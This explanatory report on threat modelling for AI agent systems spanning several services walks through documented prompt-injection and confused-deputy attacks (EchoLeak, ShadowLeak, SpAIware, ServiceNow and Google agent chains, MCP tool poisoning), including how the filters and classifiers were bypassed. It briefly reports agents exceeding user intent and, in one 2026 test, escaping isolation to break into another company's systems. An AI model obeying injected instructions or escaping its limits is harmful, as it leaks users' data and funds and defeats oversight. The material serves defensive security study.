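# Threat modelling and security review for AI agent systems that span several services

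## AI agents, services and threat models

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a computer system and what to do about it, preferably while the system is still being designed. Microsoft has had written methods for it since 1999. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, and reads the result. Threat modelling is harder for agents because they seldom work inside one piece of software. An agent might read a message from a mail system, look something up in a database that another team runs, and then ask another company's service to move money. A problem that starts in the mail system can then cause harm through the payment service.

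### The agent loop

Suppose a furniture company uses an agent to handle mail from suppliers, and an employee asks it to deal with the morning's invoices. The program around the model assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive, from standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of tools. A tool is any function or outside service that an agent can call. This agent has five tools, which let it read mail, look up an order, schedule a payment, send a reply and search the web.

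The model first outputs a request to read the mail. It can't open a mailbox itself, so the surrounding program makes the call, adds the text of the mail to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model then outputs a request for the order that an invoice for forty table tops refers to. The program fetches the order and adds it to the prompt. The amounts match, so the model outputs a request for a payment. Once the payment service confirms the payment, the model writes a closing message to the employee and the loop stops.

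Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the full previous prompt, until the conversation grows so long that Codex replaces it with a shorter version. So a sentence that arrived in an email at step one is usually still in the prompt at step nine, when the model's output determines what happens to money.

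An ordinary program could do the same job with calls its developer had written in a fixed sequence: read the invoice, find the order, compare the amounts, and pay if they agree. A reviewer could confirm from the code that no payment goes out before the comparison. The agent's code, by contrast, holds only the loop and the list of tools. Which tool it calls next depends on the model's output, and therefore on everything in the prompt, including the supplier's mail. Ten calls drawn from five tools can come in 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, sequences, not counting the different amounts and addresses each call could contain. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises reasoning about ranges of likely behaviour, including rare and severe cases, rather than one predictable path.

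The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which agents discover and call tools that others run. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to Granados (2026) in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Granados writes that before a model has tools, the user has to carry out each step it suggests. A user doing this can also stop and think before acting. By the time of the protocol's July 2026 version, developers and their build systems were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

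Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that contains the agent is the host, and each outside program that offers tools is a server. The server gives each tool a name, usually a plain-language description, and a specification of its inputs. The model chooses among the tools, a design the MCP documentation calls "model-controlled". A server's list of tools can change. Servers can also attach notes on how their tools behave, which the host's software must treat as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

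Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the operators of a mail tool and a payment tool each see only their own calls. Text can still pass from one tool to the other through the prompt, although a network diagram would show no connection between them. The host's protections also don't automatically cover everything the agent can call. Bolin writes that Codex confines its own command-line tool in a sandbox, but that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

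### Boundaries, authority and prompt injection

A service is a separately run piece of software that others use through an interface. The mail system and the payment system are services. A service boundary is the line between two services, and often also between two teams or companies.

An application boundary is the edge of what one team builds and reviews as its own. At the furniture company, it might include the agent's code, instructions and tool list, but not the mail system, order database or payment service. US government practice has a formal equivalent, the *system boundary*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines as all the components that an official authorises for operation, excluding connected systems that have their own authorisation. The rule is sensible because whoever signs for a system needs to know where it ends, but it means two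 officials can each sign for their own side of a connection while neither studies what the two systems do together.

A trust boundary is a place where data, authority or stored state passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. Practitioners don't fully agree on where to draw one. Adam Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* puts it where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Microsoft's *Threat modeling once again* also allows a boundary between components at the same privilege level if one doesn't trust the other. The broader definition suits agents better, because a supplier's email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the prompt, even though no program's privileges change.

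Authority is what an agent or service is allowed to do. An agent or service usually proves its authority with a credential or token, such as a string of characters that the payment service accepts as proof that the caller may schedule payments. The token doesn't show why the caller made the request. Egress is any route by which data or requests can leave a system. Here, the routes include sending a reply and using the web search tool, because anything the model includes in a search goes to an outside company.

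Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve them for interview. SQL injection is an older problem in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Engineers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database can never run the data. A language model has no such division, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C says that training and marking up outside text can make an attack less likely to work, but he thinks a complete fix may never come. He advises planning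 for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

He prefers another old name for the problem, the confused deputy, which means a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes an invented case in a procurement office. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action in them was taken under a legitimate identity.

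### Threat modelling and its four questions

A threat model is a written account that answers four questions about a system: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough? In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) says the questions were developed between 2006 and 2014. He now prefers "working on" to "building" in the first question, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* changed "good job" to "good enough" job in the last.

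For the invoice agent, the answer to the first question is a description of the loop, the five tools and the services behind them. An answer to the second might be that a supplier's mail could lead the agent to pay the wrong account. The third has more possible answers than engineers tend to expect, because a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. The team might remove this risk by letting the agent pay only accounts that a person has already approved. To answer the fourth, the team checks that the description matches the software and that somebody has dealt with each threat.

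Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and how data moves between them. In Microsoft's version, a circle stands for a running program, two parallel lines for stored data, a rectangle for a person or system outside the team's control, and an arrow for a data flow. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. Shostack reports that a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements.

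Drawing the diagram can itself expose mistakes. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for developers, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues work through a system that collects and analyses sales files. Their first diagram shows results flowing into a database that nobody reads. They insist on adding a reader, even though a designer might call it out of scope because the customer never mentioned one. Somebody will read that data, and it may include credit card numbers.

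For the second question, Microsoft's engineers had STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six types of threat. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced it and recommended that all of the company's product teams use it during design. The paper appeared in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, but the method spread through Microsoft's books and articles and became part of its standard development process. Each type of threat violates a property that a secure system should have.

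| Threat | Property at stake | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger sends mail that appears to come from a known supplier. |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a supplier's bank details in the order database. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee has the agent pay a friend's firm and later denies it, and no log ties the request to the payment. |
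| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent puts one supplier's confidential prices into a web search. |
| Denial of service | Availability | Ten thousand junk invoices arrive on the last day of the quarter, and the real ones wait. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A supplier who may only send mail writes instructions into an invoice, and the agent approves a payment. |

The last row is prompt injection, which follows a pattern older than language models. Among their examples of elevation of privilege, Kohnfelder and Garg list a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user because it acted under its own identity when it should have taken on the user's. This kind of failure, known as a confused deputy, can now be triggered by ordinary prose, and security groups have since drawn up threat lists specific to agents.

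To apply STRIDE, an analyst goes through the diagram element by element. Hernan and colleagues check processes against all six threats, data flows and data stores against tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties against only spoofing and repudiation. This routine is quick to learn and repeatable. But a payment service run by another company is drawn as an outside party, so the analyst considers only two threats to it, compared with six for a program the team runs itself.

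### Design review, code review and pre-deployment test

In a security design review, the people responsible for a system's security examine its planned structure before most of the code exists. They look at the diagram, the list of tools and who holds which token. The review produces a list of threats and changes to the plan, such as a rule that the agent may propose payments but a person must release them. A threat model is the natural working document for this review, and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* puts the recording of data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions in the design phase.

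A code review examines source code, usually when a developer proposes a change and before it is merged. It produces comments and corrected lines. For the invoice agent, it might reveal a payment token left in the source code or a missing check that an amount is positive.

A pre-deployment test needs software that runs. Shortly before release, testers give the software inputs in a test environment and record whether it passes or fails each test, ideally with enough detail to reproduce each failure. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing behaviour in a sandbox before production and red teaming, in which people play the attacker.

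NIST (2021) lists threat modelling, code scanning and test cases separately in its recommendations for checking software, and assigns threat modelling to "design-level security issues". NIST's *SSDF Version 1.1*, a framework for secure development, also treats reviewing readable code and testing executable code as different practices.

A design review, code review or test can be a component review, meaning a review or test of one part of a system on its own. Code reviews nearly always are, because the reviewer reads one team's change. A test is a component review when it uses a stand-in for the real payment service. A design review is one when the team's diagram details only its own application and shows everything outside it as plain boxes.

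Hernan and colleagues wrote twenty years ago that breaking a system into parts and addressing the threats to each part lets a team argue that the whole is secure, but not prove it. They also wrote that threats often appear only when someone joins systems together, which usually breaks an assumption that one of the systems relied on. Microsoft now reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. It gives no figures, so the claim rests on practitioners' experience rather than measurement.

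Shostack, however, argues for keeping threat models small, because each team is best placed to deal with threats to the part it is working on, and because a smaller share of the findings is useful to that team as the scope widens. He has a point, since the furniture company can't rewrite its payment provider's software. But the company chose to put a tool that reads strangers' mail and a tool that moves money into the same loop, and it can change that.

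An attack path is a sequence of steps, often across services, from something an attacker can influence to a harmful effect. At the furniture company, an attack path could run from a supplier's email, through the agent's prompt, to a payment. The mail system would have delivered a properly addressed message, the agent would have read it and called a tool it was allowed to use, and the payment service would have accepted a valid token. Each team's part could pass its own review, and the company would still lose the money. The question is what threat modelling and security review can do about such paths.

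## How an attack travels through services that each work as designed

EchoLeak is one of the best-documented attack paths through a commercial AI product. The product was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. An outsider could have sent an employee a single email that made Copilot pass confidential data to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May. The flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

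### One email's route through Copilot

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discovery team's account of the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the defences the attack bypassed.

The email first passed through the company's ordinary mail security, which looks for threats such as spam and infected attachments. The email contained only text, so it arrived normally. Microsoft also had a classifier, a model trained to spot text that tries to instruct an AI system, which was supposed to keep such text away from Copilot. The attacker's email never mentioned AI and read like a request to the employee, so the classifier let it through. The rest of the system relied on that screening.

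Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant text that the employee is allowed to read, and adds the best matches to the prompt. The employee is allowed to read the attacker's email because it is in their own mailbox. It is also likely to be relevant, because the attacker wrote a long message with sections on many workplace subjects so that it would match many different questions. The permission check doesn't establish who wrote a message, so the prompt now holds a stranger's text next to internal documents, and no later step treats the two differently.

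The model had no access check to make. It followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and put it into the web address of an image in the reply. The email also told the reader not to mention it, so the reply didn't show where the instructions had come from. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so a designer could reasonably have thought its reply was harmless text, shown only to someone already allowed to see everything in it.

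A filter was then meant to remove links to outside websites from the reply. Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which has more than one valid way to write a link. The filter recognised the usual one but missed another. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, as browsers do automatically. Microsoft had given the browser a list of domains from which Copilot's page could load images. The list didn't include the attacker's domain, but it did include a domain for Microsoft Teams, which has a service that fetches outside web pages to create previews. The image's address pointed to that service and included a request to fetch a page from the attacker's server. The browser allowed the request because it went to a Microsoft domain on the list, and Teams fetched the page. The stolen data was part of the address, so it ended up in the attacker's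 server logs. The list could keep data from leaving Microsoft only if the services on the listed domains didn't forward requests elsewhere.

Schneider's conference talk, *Every Component Passed Review*, slightly overstates its case in using EchoLeak to argue that the parts were all fine and the system as a whole failed. Someone who knew Markdown well could have found the gap in the link filter by testing the filter alone, and the classifier missed the kind of text it was there to catch. But the document search, the automatic loading of images and the Teams preview service all worked as their owners intended, and the attack needed all three. Aim's researchers also found a second way to get data out, through Microsoft's SharePoint, although the employee had to accept an invitation first. Data could therefore still have leaked if only the Teams route had been closed.

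Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, wrote in a note on Ravia's article that attacks of this kind had already turned up in a dozen products. He calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out.

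### Data and instructions share one channel

EchoLeak depended on prompt injection, which David C thinks may never have a complete fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around attempts to mark off untrusted text, as they have so far. Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work well either, because people often want an agent to follow such instructions, for example in a setup guide.

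A 2025 attack called ShadowLeak used this weakness against ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. It worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with hidden text instructing the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox, add it to a web address and visit that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that, unlike in EchoLeak, the request came from the AI provider's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and laptops might have seen nothing. The people who found the flaw reported it in June 2025, and the fix came in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

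Data can also leave through a command that hardly looks like communication. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another machine can be reached. `ping` first looks up the machine's name, and the lookup sends that name to whoever runs the domain. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, hidden instructions in a code file could have made the agent read secret keys and send them out as part of a name.

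### An agent lends its authority

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held Tymshare's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging information, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

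Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and the operators, with no way to indicate which it was using when it wrote to a file. He considers having the compiler reject certain file names, but then someone would have to change it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. He also notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and "became wrong" when the operators gave it the extra permission. A security reviewer who read only the code would have had no reason to object.

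Agents make this worse. Hardy's compiler used separate code for statistics and debugging, so a programmer could give each the right permission, roughly as Hardy proposed. But in the furniture company's invoice agent, the same model makes every tool call, whether the employee or a supplier's email prompted it.

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports a confused deputy at Google. Google develops Gemini CLI, a coding agent, in a public GitHub repository where anyone can open an issue to report a problem. Google had an agent that read these issues on a machine holding secret credentials. An outsider could write an issue that made the agent send out the credentials, and could then compromise the software. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Lisichkin says the score reflects a bypass inside Gemini CLI, so the attack also involved an ordinary software defect.

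### Memory carries content into later sessions

Some agents save notes and use them in later conversations. If an attacker can influence what an agent saves, the attacker's text can come back long after the email or web page that carried it is gone. By then it looks like something the agent learned from its user.

SpAIware, a well-known attack from 2024, affected ChatGPT's Mac app. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions in an untrusted document or website could get into the app's "Memories" feature, which is supposed to hold the user's preferences. After the user encountered the malicious instructions just once, the app sent all their conversations from then on to the attacker's server, again by putting the conversation text into the address of an invisible image.

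*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found that an attack can be planted and triggered at different times and in different components, which makes it harder to investigate. Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes on suppliers, and an email in March causes it to save a false note about a supplier's bank account. In May the agent pays that account. The log for May shows a genuine invoice, a lookup in the agent's own notes and an authorised payment. An investigator would have to go back two months to find the email. If several employees share the agent's memory, the person whose session goes wrong may never have received the email.

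### Tool descriptions and replies act as instructions

The prompt also includes each tool's description, which the tool's operator writes. *MCP-ITP* (2026) describes an agent connected to two servers through the Model Context Protocol, one honest and one under an attacker's control. The agent's host loads both servers' tool descriptions into the same prompt, so the attacker's text can change how the model uses the honest server's tools. The protocol's rule that one server shouldn't be able to see into another doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's server doesn't need to see into the honest one.

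A tool's replies can contain instructions too. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes attacks that rely on instructions from tools with malicious code, which do their normal job but also secretly do something else, such as sending files to an attacker. Malicious code doesn't need to influence the model, so a filter that searches prompts for suspicious instructions won't detect it.

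Either kind of tool can be harmless when someone approves it and become harmful later, which security researchers call a "rug pull". Schneider gives the scenario of a tool whose description is harmless when approved but, a week later, contains an instruction for the agent to read secret files for a supposed compliance check. App marketplaces had a similar problem before agents existed. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills, or add-ons, for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which listed changes made behind the scenes after approval among the marketplace's weaknesses.

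Researchers found few malicious tool descriptions in public registries in 2025. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) extracted about 31,000 tools from four registries, with some overlap between them, and found only 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions or other metadata. Most were demonstrations of the attack. Five had descriptions with instructions for the model to call other tools, apparently because their developers didn't realise this could cause the wrong tool to run. The low number is reassuring about the registries at that time, but a one-day scan can't detect a description that will change the following week, and it covers only public tools.

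### One agent trusts another's message

Companies increasingly let agents hand work to each other, so an attacker who can reach only a weak agent may be able to use a stronger one through it. The security company AppOmni demonstrated this in 2025 in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to manage IT requests.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, set up two of the agents that come with the product. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created an account that could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and used it to open a ticket. In the description, he instructed any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new ticket or, if it couldn't, to find another agent that could.

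When an administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, the platform searched for an agent that could do the copying and found the second. The second agent ran with the administrator's privileges, because Now Assist agents normally use the privileges of whoever started the conversation. The restricted text appeared in the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make a user an administrator.

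The administrator was allowed to use both agents, and the agents could find each other because the default settings put them in the same team and made them discoverable. ServiceNow said the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk, as The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) also reported. Costello ran the attack in his own test setup, and it works only if the tools can act without a person's approval. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but ServiceNow didn't dispute the behaviour.

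*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a second case, in the repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which is software for building agents. One agent sorted code changes proposed by the public and could read, label and comment on them. A more powerful agent started only when a trusted member of the project called for it in a comment. But the first agent commented from an account that Google had made a trusted collaborator. If an outsider could get the first agent to write a comment calling for the second, the comment would pass the check and the second agent would start.

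This worked when Lisichkin tested it in a copy of the setup. With the access he gained, an attacker could edit other people's comments and make it look as if a malicious change had passed review. Google hardened the repository but declined to pay a reward because a person would still have had to accept the change, which is a fair reason not to call it a complete attack. Within days of the discovery, Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness. The first analysed issues from the public, and a comment from its trusted account could start the second, which wrote code and ran on a machine with cloud credentials. Lisichkin couldn't tell from outside how much those credentials would have allowed.

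Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production environment. That claim depends on what counts as "real", because Costello's earlier demonstration was in a test environment and Lisichkin tested his own chain in a replica.

### How often tools combine into a path for data theft

These attacks often need a combination of ordinary tools. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a simple example found by the security company Snyk, in which one server fetches web pages and another converts files into Markdown. Instructions on a web page can make the agent read a private file with the second server and send its contents out through a network-capable server, even though each call is valid on its own.

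Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 public servers for three abilities that an attack can combine: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. They used a language model to pick out likely tools, ran those tools in a real agent application and had people check the results. They confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7%) had at least one of the abilities. The true share may be higher, since about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain. Only two servers offered all three abilities, so an attacker will usually need tools from several servers, and a review of any one server won't cover that combination.

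The team then built ten chains from popular tools and tried each one ten times, with the agent set to run tools without asking. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that always failed combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to use them together.

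The choice of model made a large difference. In a further test with a chain that fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in roughly three quarters of theirs. But the test used only three fixed versions of the malicious text, and a real attacker can keep rewriting it. The model in Google's sorting agent ignored Lisichkin's first attempts, but he succeeded after rewriting the request to look like part of the project's normal procedure.

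*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how often two add-ons that seem safe separately become risky together. The add-ons are skills for coding agents, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install from a public registry. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed an automatic check for dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. The same check flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills.

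Most of those flags were false alarms. When people reviewed a sample of 200, weighted to match the full set, about 18% were real risks. Multiplying that by the share of pairs flagged gives an estimate of 4% of all pairs, assuming that pairs flagged for several reasons are as likely to be real risks as pairs flagged for one. At that rate, someone who installed ten of these skills at random would have 45 pairs and could expect about two of them to be risky. People don't install skills at random, though, and nobody in the study counted which skills users had actually installed together.

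A risky pair also doesn't make an agent more willing to misbehave. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a suspicious program, changing only the installed skills. The models agreed in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills and in 11 of 18 with a pair that the check had flagged. The installed tools determine what an agent could do, but the model and the request largely determine whether it tries, so the 4% is best read as a measure of opportunity.

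A much larger scan, *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), covered 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers and also found cases where data could flow dangerously from one tool to another. But it mapped only connections between tools on the same server, so it can't show how often tools from different servers combine.

### Harm with no attacker

Agents can also cause harm across several services without any outsider trying to make them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this agent failure as "side-effect amplification", in which harmless actions add up to a harmful chain.

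Suppose the furniture company splits its invoice work between two agents. A German supplier sends an invoice for "1.250" euros, meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty. The first agent reads it as €1.25 and passes on that amount. The second agent has no access to the original invoice, so it pays €1.25 and marks the bill as settled. The supplier stops deliveries, but the company's records show that it paid. No message is malicious and no one exceeds their authority. The misreading leads to an underpayment because the second agent treats the first one's answer as fact.

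An agent can also pursue its task in ways its user would have forbidden. If an employee tells the invoice agent to clear every overdue bill by noon and the order database stops responding, the agent might approve payments by comparing them with old emails instead. Unlike an agent that passes on an error, this agent may have all the correct information. The most serious known examples came from tests at AI companies in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents got around their isolation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

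An analyst who looks only for attack paths will miss both of these problems, since an attack path begins with something an attacker can influence. Some limits on an agent's authority help whatever the cause of the problem, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies its requirements to manipulation, model errors and misaligned goals. For example, restricting the invoice agent to approved accounts guards against a misread account number as well as a fraudulent email, although the agent could still pay an approved supplier ten times too much.

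## Why secure parts can make an insecure whole

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a system can be insecure even if each of its parts is secure. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied machines that each keep a secret on their own but leak it when connected. His machines are far simpler than AI agents, which makes it easier to see how a fault can lie in the connection between two machines rather than in either machine.

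### Noninterference

Noninterference means that activity at the secret level of a system does not affect what an outsider sees. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) credits the idea to the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer. To test a deterministic machine for it, you list every command the machine received, delete the secret ones and run the machine again on the rest. The outsider must see the same output both times.

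Noninterference is stricter than an ordinary access check, which only stops an outsider from opening a secret file. Noninterference also rules out indirect hints, such as a public error message that appears only when the secret file exists. Lecture slides from UC Davis (2026) give the example of a machine that stores one secret bit and one public bit. The machine satisfies noninterference if secret commands change only the secret bit, but not if they also change the public bit.

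Many real systems handle messages that arrive at unpredictable times, so the same commands can lead to different outputs. McCullough extended the definition to cover these systems. His version, generalised noninterference, requires that anything an outsider sees be possible whatever secret inputs the system received. It concerns only what is possible, so a system can satisfy it even if a public output is much more likely with one secret than with another.

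### Two machines that report odd or even

UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) gives a version of McCullough's example with two machines, cat and dog. Each receives and sends secret messages, and nobody outside can predict how many it will send. At some point cat produces a public "stop count" signal, which dog receives. Each machine then counts the secret messages it has received and sent, and publishes 0 if the total is even or 1 if it is odd.

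Suppose cat has received four secret messages and publishes a 1, which means it has sent an odd number. If it had received five, it could still have published a 1 by sending an even number. An outsider can't see the messages cat sent, so they can't learn anything from the 1 about the messages it received. The same is true when cat publishes a 0, and for whatever dog publishes, so each machine satisfies noninterference.

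Now someone connects the machines so that they exchange secret messages that arrive instantly. Cat still receives secret messages from outside, but dog receives them only from cat.

| Secret messages from outside | Messages between cat and dog | Cat's total | Dog's total | Cat and dog publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 and 1 |
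| 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 and 0 |

A message between the machines counts once in each total, because one machine sent it and the other received it. So the totals differ only by the number of messages from outside. If the two published digits differ, an outsider knows that an odd number of secret messages came in, and therefore at least one. Matching digits show only that the number was even. The lecture slides conclude that it must be zero, which the third row of the table contradicts. Bishop (2024), in *Extra Credit #F*, an exercise for the same course, has students prove the correct version.

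Before the machines are connected, each one's unpredictable messages act as random noise that hides what it has received. Connecting them adds the same noise to both totals, so anyone who compares the totals can cancel it out.

This leak is an emergent behaviour, meaning a property of the connected system that no single part has. A reviewer with both machines' specifications and a drawing of the connection could predict the leak before anyone built the system, but even a careful reviewer couldn't predict it from cat's specification alone.

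### Which connections preserve security

In McCullough's example, one machine feeds the other, the other sends messages back, and both publish results. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) shows that generalised noninterference holds when systems run side by side without a connection, and when they form a chain in which one system's output becomes the next one's input. It can fail when there is feedback, meaning that the second system also sends output back to the first. McLean concluded that feedback was "the culprit" in McCullough's example.

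Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback. They also showed how to connect systems so that noninterference survives with feedback. The UC Davis lecture includes a rule of this kind, under which a secret message from one system to another can arrive only after the next public event. If cat sent dog a message just before the stop signal, the message would then count in cat's total but not in dog's. The two totals would no longer contain the same noise, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the number of outside messages.

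McLean shows that feedback can create a leak even when none of the machines leaked before they were connected. In his version, each machine answers secret requests. When a machine gets a signal to stop and has no unanswered requests, it publishes "nothing to cancel" half the time. A fast enough machine never has unanswered requests, so it publishes the message half the time whatever happens at the secret level.

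Once the machines are connected, each one's answers become requests to the other. If a malicious program on the secret side floods the pair with requests, at least one machine always has something left to answer. The two then never publish "nothing to cancel" together, whereas they do so a quarter of the time if the program sends none. The program can use this difference to send a message to an outsider. McLean calculates that each signal carries about a sixth of a bit. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take roughly 1,500 signals.

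Some stricter properties still hold when parts are connected in a feedback loop. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described one called restrictiveness, which requires a machine to respond to a public input the same way whatever secret activity came just before it. McLean's alternative, separability, requires the secret and public sides to behave like two unconnected computers. This is simpler but rules out some harmless systems, such as one that sends the secret side a log of everything public users do. Zakinthinos and Lee later defined a property that allows such a log, stops secrets from reaching the public side and still holds when parts are combined. Designers can therefore build a secure whole from parts, but they have to consider the connections when choosing what to require of each part.

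McLean also points out that a correct implementation of a secure design can be insecure. For example, a specification that allows a program to publish anything at any time satisfies noninterference, because every public output is possible whatever the secrets are. But a program that always publishes its secret input also meets that specification. Reviewing the design therefore isn't enough to establish that the finished program keeps secrets.

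### How far the theorems apply to agents

Feedback is common in agent systems. Every tool reply that the furniture company's invoice agent receives can influence its next call, so even a payment confirmation is feedback. Saved notes and the results that agents send back to each other are feedback too. The company could avoid it only if the agent read an invoice, produced a payment request and never learned what happened to it.

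Even connecting the services in a one-way chain wouldn't make the agent safe. The theorems about chains assume that each part satisfies noninterference on its own, and a language model doesn't. Its output can depend on anything in the prompt, and users want it to, because an invoice agent would be useless if the invoice didn't affect what it did. In EchoLeak, the stolen data only had to travel one way, from the employee's files through Copilot to the attacker's server.

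Noninterference has a counterpart for attacks that change what a system does. McLean describes it as a requirement that low-level input must not affect what a high-level user sees. For the invoice agent, this would mean that a stranger's text must not affect payments. That is too strict, since a real invoice should lead to a payment. The company needs a more selective rule, such as one that lets an invoice supply an amount but never change the bank account. Secrecy needs exceptions too, because telling a supplier that its invoice has been paid reveals something from the company's private records.

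The theorems therefore support only the conclusion that, in general, checking each part of an agent system separately is not enough to establish that the whole is secure. They don't measure how likely a company's agent is to leak data or how much feedback adds to the risk. Tests of real tool combinations are better evidence on those questions.

### Formal results for agents and tools

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that two safe sets of agent abilities can become unsafe when combined. Spera models a system as a set of abilities and a set of rules. Under each rule, certain abilities together produce another. A set of abilities is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never produces a forbidden ability.

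The proof needs only three abilities and one rule. Suppose one of the furniture company's agents can read confidential prices and another can send mail to outsiders. The third ability, sending confidential prices to outsiders, is forbidden and requires both of the others. Neither agent has both, so they can send the prices out only by working together.

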